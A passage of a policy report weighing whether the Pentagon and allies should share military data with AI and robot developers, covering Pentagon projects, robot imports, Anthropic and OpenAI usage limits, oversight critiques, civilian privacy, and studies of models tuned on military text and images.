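| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it | Logs from drones and robots in the trials |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike | Sensor reports, past plans, battle assessments |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, closely tied to development and operations | Records of real operations, to check the simulations |
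| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Measurements and reports on enemy equipment |
| Project Grant | Deter enemies with "dynamic pressure" in place of fixed deployments | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading models, at all classification levels | Documents that staff enter |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build agents quickly and securely for office work | Administrative records |

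Hegseth does not list the datasets, so the last column is an inference. The projects seem to differ widely in how much they depend on sharing. GenAI.mil needs hardly any military data for training, but Open Arsenal could not work without some of the Pentagon's most closely held intelligence.

The strategy backs the projects with strong incentives. Each service and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the first seven, and the AI office ranks these by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. Officials who plan a military exercise without meaningful use of AI can expect a review of its funding. A commander who withholds data slows down a project that the deputy secretary checks every month. The data-access rules described earlier add to the pressure to share.

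### From a hearing in 2023 to a presidential directive

Wang's request in 2023 was narrower than what Hegseth ordered in 2026. Wang wanted the Pentagon to store its data centrally so that it could train its own military models, and to spend a larger share of its budget on AI. He estimated that China was spending roughly ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI. Hegseth also saw data as an advantage, but wanted it used with commercial models, which companies own and frequently replace.

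In June 2026 President Trump signed a directive extending the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security system. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, build high-security computing facilities for future systems, and recruit a reserve of outside experts. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or change a system that troops depend on without prior approval. The directive replaces President Biden's 2024 directive, which the Trump administration blames for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers.

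The fact sheet does not mention giving military data to developers, but two of these orders would make wide sharing easier. One covers secure computing facilities, which the Pentagon lacks for training models on classified files. The other calls for using several suppliers, which protects the Pentagon if one withdraws or falls behind but also gives more companies a reason to ask for the data.

The directive sets stricter reliability requirements than the January strategy. According to the White House, agencies must ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", and commanders remain accountable for them. Supporters of moving fast could argue that these conditions address the worry about imperfect alignment, though how well they do so depends on whether agencies can test for these qualities at the pace Hegseth set.

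### The case for robots

Supporters of robotics make a related argument in which factories matter as much as data. Michael Robbins presented it to a House subcommittee in April, in *Robots Made in America* (Robbins, 2026). He heads the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade association whose members make drones and robots and would gain from government orders.

Robbins argues that robots improve mainly through use. A company's robots record what goes right and wrong at customers' sites, and the company uses those recordings to improve the next version, which sells to more customers. A country that starts this cycle early gets better robots and cheaper parts, and its lead grows. Robbins thinks the United States still leads in much of the research but is falling behind in production and use. Robbins cites a think-tank figure that only 8.3% of American manufacturing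 firms have any robots. SCSP gives 12%, counting factories instead of firms.

The cycle is hard to start. Suppose a new general-purpose robot costs $300,000 and works at a third of the speed of a person. A warehouse would lose money on it, so it waits for a better model, which the manufacturer cannot develop without customers. An army engineer unit might buy the same robot to approach a suspected mine, because the alternative is to send a soldier. The unit can accept the high price and slow work, and every approach gives the manufacturer another recording.

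A defence department can also supply the varied data that robot developers lack, because its staff load ammunition, refuel aircraft, clear rubble and repair engines, often outdoors and in bad weather. Robbins urged Congress to support shared data and test sites for robots, and to use federal purchasing to help trusted manufacturers, but did not ask for military data. SCSP's proposed data foundry has a similar purpose to Robbins's proposals.

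Supporters also want the factories to be in the United States. SCSP recommends that the Pentagon create a network of AI-enabled factories that can switch between products. In peacetime they might make car parts, and in a war they could make whatever the armed forces were running out of. SCSP also wants a national office to track and promote these factories. In 2025 the Pentagon partnered with the mining company MP Materials to speed up an American supply of rare-earth magnets, which go into the motors of robots and many weapons. Robbins wants similar public support for robot sensors, batteries and electronics.

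Robbins fears that what happened with small drones will happen with robots. Chinese companies, with state help, sold drones so cheaply that American manufacturers lost much of the market, and drones then became important weapons in Ukraine. In a Federal Register proclamation on drone imports, the administration concluded that the country relies too heavily on foreign drones and parts. Most commercial and industrial drones contain critical foreign parts, even those assembled in the United States. Robbins notes that China's army already uses robot dogs in exercises.

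### Robot numbers in China and the United States

Robbins supported the argument with figures for 2023. The gap was wider in 2025, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and Stan's *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (2026).

| | China | United States |
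|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2023 | 276,288 | 37,587 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
| Change over the two years | Up 28% | Up about 2% |
| Share of world installations in 2025 | 59% | About 6% |

China installed about seven times as many robots as the United States in 2023 and about nine times as many in 2025. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed there in 2025. Robbins adds that China accounted for more than 80% of the humanoid robots installed worldwide that year, and that its government has announced a venture capital fund of about $137 billion for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies.

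These totals partly reflect the size of China's factory workforce. China has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Robot Report, fewer than the United States, which ranks eighth worldwide. Supporters can reasonably answer that the total matters more for their argument, because gears become cheaper to make as a supplier makes more of them, however many workers there are per robot.

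China's lead in robot installations is better evidence of strength in manufacturing than of a lead in robot data. Most industrial robots are fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement, and a hundred thousand arms making the same weld would produce very little useful training data for a robot foundation model.

### Robot imports as a security threat

The Trump administration has accepted much of the argument about factories. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made robots that walk on two or four legs to its list of banned products, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*. A White House task force had concluded that such robots could pose a cybersecurity risk. Officials told the press that they also wanted to bring important industries back to the United States, according to Reuters' *Trump administration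 to ban new Chinese robots and inverters* (2026).

On 28 October Trump signed a broader proclamation on robots, industrial machinery and their parts. It followed an investigation that the Commerce Department opened in September 2025 under a 1962 law letting the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to Stan, the proclamation gives several defence-related reasons. The United States needs these machines to build aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions, but it imports most types of them, and American companies do not make enough to meet national security needs. Some foreign components also have "significant cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The proclamation names no country, although China is the obvious concern.

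The administration may worry about this fairly small industry because, if a rival cut off the supply of machines, the damage could spread to a much larger part of the economy. American manufacturers shipped about $7.1 trillion of goods in 2024, while production of robotics and industrial equipment came to about $86 billion, according to figures in the proclamation reported by EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). The administration also considers humanoid robots, four-legged robots and autonomous ground vehicles directly useful to the armed forces, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the trade press. Brendan Schulman of the American robot manufacturer Boston Dynamics took the proclamation as a strong sign that the government would support a domestic supply chain.

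So far Trump has ordered only trade talks, with a progress report due within 180 days, and has kept tariffs and quotas in reserve. Tariffs would favour American robot manufacturers but raise costs for American factories that still have to buy foreign machines. Bob Little, a former robotics strategist at the components company Novanta, worries most about parts such as sensors, actuators and precision gears, which are in short supply domestically. The Pentagon could therefore buy only American robots and still depend on foreign suppliers for their parts.

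## The case for strict limits

People who want limits on military AI disagree about how closely the armed forces and AI companies should work together. Anthropic and OpenAI want to supply the Pentagon but refuse to allow a few uses. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, want the armed forces and AI companies to work less closely together. They ask for independent testing, less reliance on a few firms and perhaps separate military models.

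### Anthropic and OpenAI: cooperation on conditions

On 26 February 2026, during Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive wrote that democracies need AI to defend themselves and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

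Amodei objects to domestic surveillance partly because the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Piecing these records together by hand for millions of people would take too long, but a powerful model could turn them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow much of this surveillance.

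The objection to autonomous weapons is more practical. Amodei thinks these weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but he says today's frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper oversight does not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted. Such research would probably need realistic military data, so Anthropic's position on weapons could well lead to more data sharing.

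OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company wanted to supply the military because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. It also hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI companies.

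OpenAI relies heavily on controlling how its models run to enforce its limits. The models run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge" devices such as the computer aboard a drone. OpenAI also operates its own safety software, including classifiers that can check for forbidden uses, and its employees with security clearances follow the work.

The two companies differ most over whether the contract should forbid things that the law permits. Amodei wanted it to forbid some of them. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing law, fixed in the contract as it stood at signing, already ruled out mass domestic surveillance. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an added ban on deliberately tracking Americans through purchased data, the gap that Amodei had described.

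Anthropic and OpenAI also have different reasons for keeping their models out of autonomous weapons. Anthropic's objection would mostly no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. OpenAI argues that a model in a data centre cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, an argument that would apply however good the model became. But a drone with a data link could receive its target from a model hundreds of miles away, so OpenAI also depends on its classifiers and staff to detect such use.

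Outsiders cannot judge how well system oversight would work, because the government blacked out the whole section on it in the copy of OpenAI's contract that The Intercept obtained. Anthropic may not have been able to see much of how the military used its tools either. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used them in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

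Both companies assume that a supplier may refuse a use that the law allows. Pentagon officials reply that the military should make such decisions, and that it cannot argue with a company over individual uses before or after an operation. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* gives the example of a weapon that could destroy a drone swarm almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. Voters can remove a government that judges this badly, but not a chief executive. This is a strong argument about who should decide how much risk to accept, but a weaker one about who should judge how large the risk is, because the developer has usually tested the model more than anyone else. Even so, one person familiar with the talks told Axios that the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain scenarios.

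Supporters of sharing can also reply that refusal leaves the work to less careful suppliers. Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and that Palantir quickly took over the contract. While Anthropic was still refusing in 2026, xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful use at any classification level. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude.

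Anthropic's refusal has not stopped the military from doing the work, but it may affect the terms. OpenAI's red lines cover both of Anthropic's, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same agreement. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have got its terms if Anthropic had given in. If every careful company accepted any lawful use for fear of being replaced, the Pentagon would have no reason to offer any of them limits.

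### The Brennan Center on thin oversight

Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, accept that AI may help the military, for example by predicting when equipment will need repair. But they object that the Pentagon is buying AI faster than independent reviewers can check it, while the sellers gain more influence over the checks.

Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office is responsible for 268 weapons systems. The Pentagon's own rules require senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development, but the Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever had to undergo this review. In 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. The EU's AI Act does not provide such oversight for Europe's armed forces because it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points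 out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

The military may not have the records that an investigator would need. A US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Yet when The Independent and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

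Toh and Ayoub give several examples of companies shaping the rules for their own products. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which sells it language model tools, to develop a framework for testing military language models. The Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI, though it says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. Industry leaders have also asked the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to let Boeing do some of its own safety checks, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes.

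If a strike destroys the wrong house, an investigator would need to learn why the model flagged it. Even the developer may be unable to explain that, the intelligence behind the strike is secret, and the company may treat the software's design as a trade secret. Toh and Ayoub call this combination a "triple black box". A 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, found that contractors often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked suitable staff and tools to check them.

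This argument depends on independent testers finding faults that sellers and eager users would miss or play down. Toh and Ayoub cite test results that suggest serious faults have existed. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. In 2021, an Air Force system for detecting missile threats was right only 25% of the time when the footage came from an unfamiliar angle.

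Those figures are old and describe image recognition software, so they are a poor guide to today's frontier models. Supporters of sharing can also cite the Air Force result, because footage from more angles might have fixed the problem.

Supporters can also point to what happened without such software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reports that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than trained analysts could watch, and that some of it was never reviewed. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Using imperfect software to pick out images for a person to examine is better than leaving them unseen, but that doesn't justify cutting the number of testers while buying more software.

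Toh and Ayoub want more testing, public summaries of high-impact systems, and contracts that give the Pentagon enough access to audit what it buys. They also want Congress to set up a commission on the risks of using the same models for commercial and military purposes. Some of their criticisms are about loopholes in President Biden's 2024 directive, which Trump has since replaced.

### The AI Now Institute on unsafe foundations

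Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic has drawn its line in the wrong place. Khlaaf argues that if Anthropic's models are too unreliable to control a weapon, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to a person. The person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but people tend to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer with thirty seconds to approve each target may catch few of those mistakes.

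Khlaaf also says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries link several AI systems, so one system's errors feed into the next. For example, one system might translate an intercepted call, another identify the speaker, a third locate the phone and a fourth rank the target. If each were right nine times out of ten, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

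Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, a model confused "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list before someone caught the mistake. The case shows that human checks sometimes catch such errors.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from the institute, argues that the problem comes from the AI industry's looser risk thresholds displacing established safety engineering standards. Safety engineers have long required evidence that a critical system is reliable enough for its intended purpose, and by that standard many AI systems would be unfit for military use. Khlaaf, who used to work on safety in nuclear defence and aviation, wants military AI to meet the same kind of standard.

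In *Mind the Gap*, the institute's researchers Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate about dangerous AI has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, which militaries already use AI for. They favour separating military models from commercial ones, partly because commercial models have learned from personal data that could help someone choose targets.

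Khlaaf's case is strongest if generative models will always be unreliable. Khlaaf says they will, because they produce probable answers and will always fabricate some. But Khlaaf gives accuracy figures of 50% in one place and 30 to 60% in another without specifying the task or the model, and accuracy depends heavily on both. A current frontier model may be excellent at translating a formal letter and poor at interpreting a bad recording of slang. The Pentagon could test the model on each job separately and use it only where it does better than the available people.

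Khlaaf expects models to fail most in situations unlike their training data, and war often produces such situations. Sharing operational data can reduce this problem, which is an argument for sharing, but it can't remove the problem because an enemy will deliberately do things that are in nobody's records. Better models might even make automation bias worse, because people will check a computer's output less carefully when it is nearly always right.

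Some campaigners go further than the institute's engineering argument. More than 200 organisations, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, want governments and companies to immediately stop using AI in military targeting, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*.

### Toh and Mullins on dependence

Toh and Margaret Mullins, an adviser to the deputy defense secretary from 2023 to 2025, object that the military mostly rents its AI, a problem that better models would not solve. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. The Pentagon therefore has limited control over the models, algorithms and data flows behind decisions about whom to strike. Toh and Mullins think that even a Pentagon victory over Anthropic left this dependence largely in place.

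Toh and Mullins fear that AI will go the same way as the defence industry, whose present state they trace to a change in policy that began in the late 1970s. During the Second World War, government planners told industry what to make and set many of the prices. Later governments handed more of the development work to companies, expecting competition to make it faster and cheaper, and lost the expertise to do it themselves. Mergers then reduced the industry from more than 75 firms to five dominant ones, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

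Toh and Mullins would still let the Pentagon buy commercial technology, but they want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, above all the data systems that models learn from. Under this plan, a developer could still work with military data, but it would be harder for any company to become the only one that knows how to use the data.

The plan works only if the government can build such systems reasonably well, and its record raises doubts. The Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing a system called MARS to replace a Cold War-era one. Palantir says the results are unreliable and that the agency broke the law by refusing to consider a commercial product, according to Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026). Palantir wants the business, so its account should be read with caution, but the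 Pentagon's trouble with Advana also suggests that the government struggles to build these systems.

Toh and Mullins accept that rebuilding expertise would be inefficient and expensive at first. Supporters of moving fast would rather use several suppliers, as Trump's June directive requires, but the Pentagon would still be renting from all of them.

### People who never agreed to be in the data

Much operational data records people who never agreed to its use. Drone video shows farmers and drivers as well as fighters. Maven also draws on phone locations and social media, according to Toh and Ayoub, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data. In its work on Ukraine, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how civilians can now broadcast what they see faster than the armed forces can. Armies process what people post on TikTok, X and Telegram, so someone who films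 a passing tank to warn the neighbours may be adding to a military dataset.

The civil-liberties objection is that the data's purpose has changed. A person who lets a weather app see their location has not agreed to help an army find targets. If a developer trains a model on the location data, the person cannot easily withdraw it.

Wrong inferences can also harm people. An American programme called SKYNET used phone records from Pakistan to look for terrorists, and misidentified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because the journalist regularly travelled to report from areas where militants were active. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Hill (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026) that the public's mistrust of government and technology companies had built up over decades.

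Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on surveillance protect Americans, so they do little for most of these people. Neither company's limits protect an Iraqi family whose house appears in drone video, and Amodei explicitly supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

This argument holds only if people keep some claim over a record even after an army has lawfully collected it. Supporters of sharing can reply that no army could ask permission from everyone it watches in a war, and that the laws of war protect civilians in other ways. They can also say that leaving civilians out of the training data might endanger them, because a model trained on few examples of families loading vans could misclassify such a family as a crew loading weapons.

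That is a good reason to keep civilians in some training footage, but it does not justify every later use. An army could blur faces, leave out phone records and forbid the developer to use the footage in commercial products. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Such a ban would protect Americans' phone records but not affect drone video taken abroad.

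### Robot makers who refuse to arm their robots

In October 2022 six robotics companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. The pledge also covers the software they develop for advanced robots. In their open letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), the companies warned of "new risks of harm" from armed robots that anyone can buy and that can reach places where people live and work. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, gave a more commercial reason in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), saying that the public will not widely accept robots it cannot trust.

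The pledge concerns weapons, so a signatory could still sell an army a robot for approaching suspected mines. Sharing physical data makes it harder to separate such uses from weapons. Suppose the army gives a developer recordings of robots climbing stairs and opening doors, to help build a rescue robot. A model trained on them would also help an armed robot enter a house. A company that wants to keep its pledge would have to control who gets its model as well as who buys its robots.

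Playter's reason assumes that an armed robot would damage trust in unarmed ones of the same kind. Supporters of military robotics can reply that rivals will arm theirs anyway. Some American companies are also willing to do so. Tangermann (2026) reported in September that Foundation, a San Francisco company, had signed a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid robot soldiers (*These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*). The head of a company testing humanoids in Ukraine expects them to go to war as early as 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026).

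Such announcements may exaggerate how easily others can take over the work. In November, Focal News reported that federal records and experts contradict Foundation's claims about its Pentagon contracts and battlefield deployments (*SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields, Raising Ethical and Technical*, 2026). Experienced manufacturers may therefore delay armed robots by refusing to build them, even if they cannot prevent them.

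### Where the two sides part and where they agree

| Issue | Those who favour wide sharing | Those who favour strict limits | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mistake is worse | Moving too slowly | Relying on models that nobody independent has tested | No |
| Lawful uses that a developer considers unsafe | The military decides | Anthropic and OpenAI: the developer may refuse some. Toh and Ayoub: Congress should tighten the law | No |
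| Who should run the main data systems | Largely companies, under contract | Toh and Mullins: the government should run key parts itself | No |
| People who appear in the data | Existing law is enough | They need tighter limits on collection and reuse | No |
| Who answers for a strike | Commanders | People, including those who design the system and choose to use it | Partly |
| Whether the military should use AI at all | Yes | Mostly yes, though many campaigners want none in targeting | Mostly |
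| Relying on a single supplier | Dangerous | Dangerous | Yes |

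## Whether defence data makes models and robots better

If training on defence data adds little to a model, a defence department has no reason to take the risks of sharing it. Researchers have tested this fairly carefully for military text, but only with text that anyone can download. Ukraine shares millions of labelled battlefield images but has published very few results. For robots, most of the evidence comes from civilian data.

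### Language models and military text

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, analysts at the US Army's Research and Analysis Center were using a small, freely available model on classified networks to summarise reports from a large field experiment. The model handled ordinary prose but did poorly on jargon and descriptions of equipment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the centre responded by downloading more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 60 million words, and using them to tune three generations of a model called TRACLM.

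The publications taught the model what Army terms mean. When the researchers asked about getting "Class III" and "Class V" supplies to an advancing armoured brigade, TRACLM correctly took these to be fuel and ammunition. A similar model without the Army training took them to be consumables and repair parts.

The researchers also gave several models 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at West Point and the Army's staff college.

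| Model | Tuned on Army text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, third generation | Yes | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B, built on the same original model | No | 60.8% |
| Mixtral, about eight times as large | No | 70.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, newer and about the same size | No | 72.9% |

Training on Army text added about nine points to the exam score, compared with a model with the same starting weights. But Llama 3, which Meta released while the Army was still working on TRACLM, scored three points higher than TRACLM with no Army tuning. That lead is about 17 questions and could be luck. TRACLM did much better at judging whether one sentence of a military document follows from another, at 85.6% against 59.5%, perhaps because it was trained on so many such documents. TRACLM's exam score had risen from 31.5% in the first generation, but the researchers moved to a better general model each time, so some of that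 rise did not come from Army data.

A year later, EdgeRunner AI reported that a model it had tuned, and sells, could match a frontier model. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, its employees FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) tuned gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5 on four tests, each at three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, and had another AI model grade the answers. The table shows which model did better wherever the difference was statistically significant.

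| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and related work | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

EdgeRunner won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. In many of the ties, the test was too small to show which model was better. In cyber operations at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the result still counted as a tie. In combat medicine at high reasoning, it made about 69% more. On the one large test, it made about 5% fewer errors at medium reasoning.

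The company keeps the questions and absolute scores secret for security reasons, although it offers military staff an audit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "5% fewer errors" means 19 wrong answers instead of 20 or 1,900 instead of 2,000. The main results also compare the tuned model with GPT-5, not with the untuned gpt-oss-20b, so it is unclear how much the military text contributed.

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, do make that comparison. They work at two South Korean universities and at the defence company Hanwha Systems, which paid for nearly all the research. They started with a small Chinese model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it on about 107 million tokens (fragments of words) of public US doctrine and government documents. They then tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers, some based on ten years of defence news, and tested it on questions about passages kept out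 of the training data.

| Model | 973 multiple-choice questions | 2,638 written answers (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before tuning | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after tuning | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, untuned | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, untuned | 92.2% | 72.3 |

Tuning let the small model outperform one nearly four times its size. It also closed about 70% of the gap to GPT-5 on the multiple-choice questions and about half on the written answers. GPT-5 may have had some advantage, because the researchers used it to decide which questions were good enough to keep. The tuned model also had an advantage, because its training questions and the test questions came from the same automated process, so it may have partly learned the style of the test. Training the model on the documents first added only 1.4 points to what the later stages of tuning achieved alone.

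Recalling doctrine is also a narrow skill. *WARBENCH* (Li et al., 2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well their decisions complied with the law. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a general frontier model, scored 92%. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 31%, and small models often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. The study did not test the effect of tuning, but an army that tunes a small model to run offline should check its legal compliance as well as its knowledge of field manuals.

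Small models are useful to the military because they can run on a laptop, which keeps working when an enemy has cut the link to the data centre. But for a department that can reach a frontier model, the case for tuning on public doctrine is weak. TRACLM lost its advantage on the Army exam when the next good general model came out. The two later studies used GPT-5 as the standard to beat, but it dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

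However, the data can remain useful after a model trained on it becomes outdated. Training the third TRACLM took 26 hours on four processors, so the Army could train a new version whenever a better open model came out. With a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, the developer would have to agree each time.

All three tuning studies used public text, which the developers of frontier models could have collected themselves. An army's unpublished repair reports might add much more, because no general model can have learned what is in them. The studies' main results also do not show whether tuning beats retrieval with an untuned model. Retrieval may be enough if a report answers a mechanic's question. Tuning is more likely to help when the useful knowledge is spread across thousands of reports, such as which noises tend to come before which failures.

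### Finding vehicles in images

Pictures of tanks half hidden by trees are much harder to find online than field manuals, so one would expect military images to add more than military text. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested how well civilian data works without such images in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They come from European research institutes and arms companies, and the European Defence Fund paid for the work.

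Researchers ran eight families of standard detection software, which draws boxes around objects in an image, on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles filmed at military sites in France and Norway. The frames had never been public, so the software could not have trained on them. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least half. The final score, average precision, combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of real objects the software finds. A perfect score is 100%.

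The best program scored 29.3%, which is a poor result, though the score is not the share of vehicles it found. After the researchers tuned the programs on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities, the best score rose from 18.7% to 27.1% on images from the air but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on images from the ground. Every program did badly on small objects seen from above, which matter a great deal to an army watching drone video.

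Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, but they did not try it, since they used the military frames only for testing. They did show directly that footage from the right angle helps, even when it is civilian. Some of the errors were harmless. The hand-drawn boxes included the tank's gun barrel and the software's often did not, which lowered the score even though the software had found the tank.

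Civilian aerial images cause similar trouble. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five programs that look for whatever objects a user names. On 3,592 aerial images with 80 object categories, the best program had an F1 score, another combination of precision and completeness, of only 27.6%. When the programs had to choose among only about three categories per image, one performance measure improved fifteenfold. The programs mostly confused one kind of object with another, so an army could get part of this improvement by giving the software a shorter list of categories.

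Both studies tested compact detection software. Liezenga and colleagues did not test general models that handle both images and text, leaving them for future work, so frontier models may already do better on the same frames.

### What Ukraine shares

Ukraine has gone furthest in letting outsiders train on military images. Its defence ministry's platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds about 5 million labelled battlefield frames, roughly 1,500 times as many as Liezenga and colleagues had. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform comes from the team behind DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to track the battle, and DELTA supplies most of the frames. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

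Ukraine opened the platform to its own companies first. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that allies could also use the country's data to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Agreements followed with Germany in April and Britain on 24 August. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, calls Britain the first foreign partner on Avengers, the platform Ukraine itself uses for training. Allies had previously received training data but not access to the platform.

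Ukraine shares its data on strict terms. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of data to protect troops who are still fighting. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. The British ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, above all for drones that keep working without satellite navigation or a reliable radio link. Presumably companies may take their trained models away, since they would need them to use the results in drones.

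A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, serves developers of interceptor drones. It runs on Palantir software and holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it by June 2026. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that the public announcements do not cover data rights or commercial terms, so nobody outside the arrangement can tell who owns a model trained there.

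Ukraine hopes to get better drones in return. The government wants every front-line drone to have computer vision and AI as soon as possible and is bringing in foreign companies to speed this up, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

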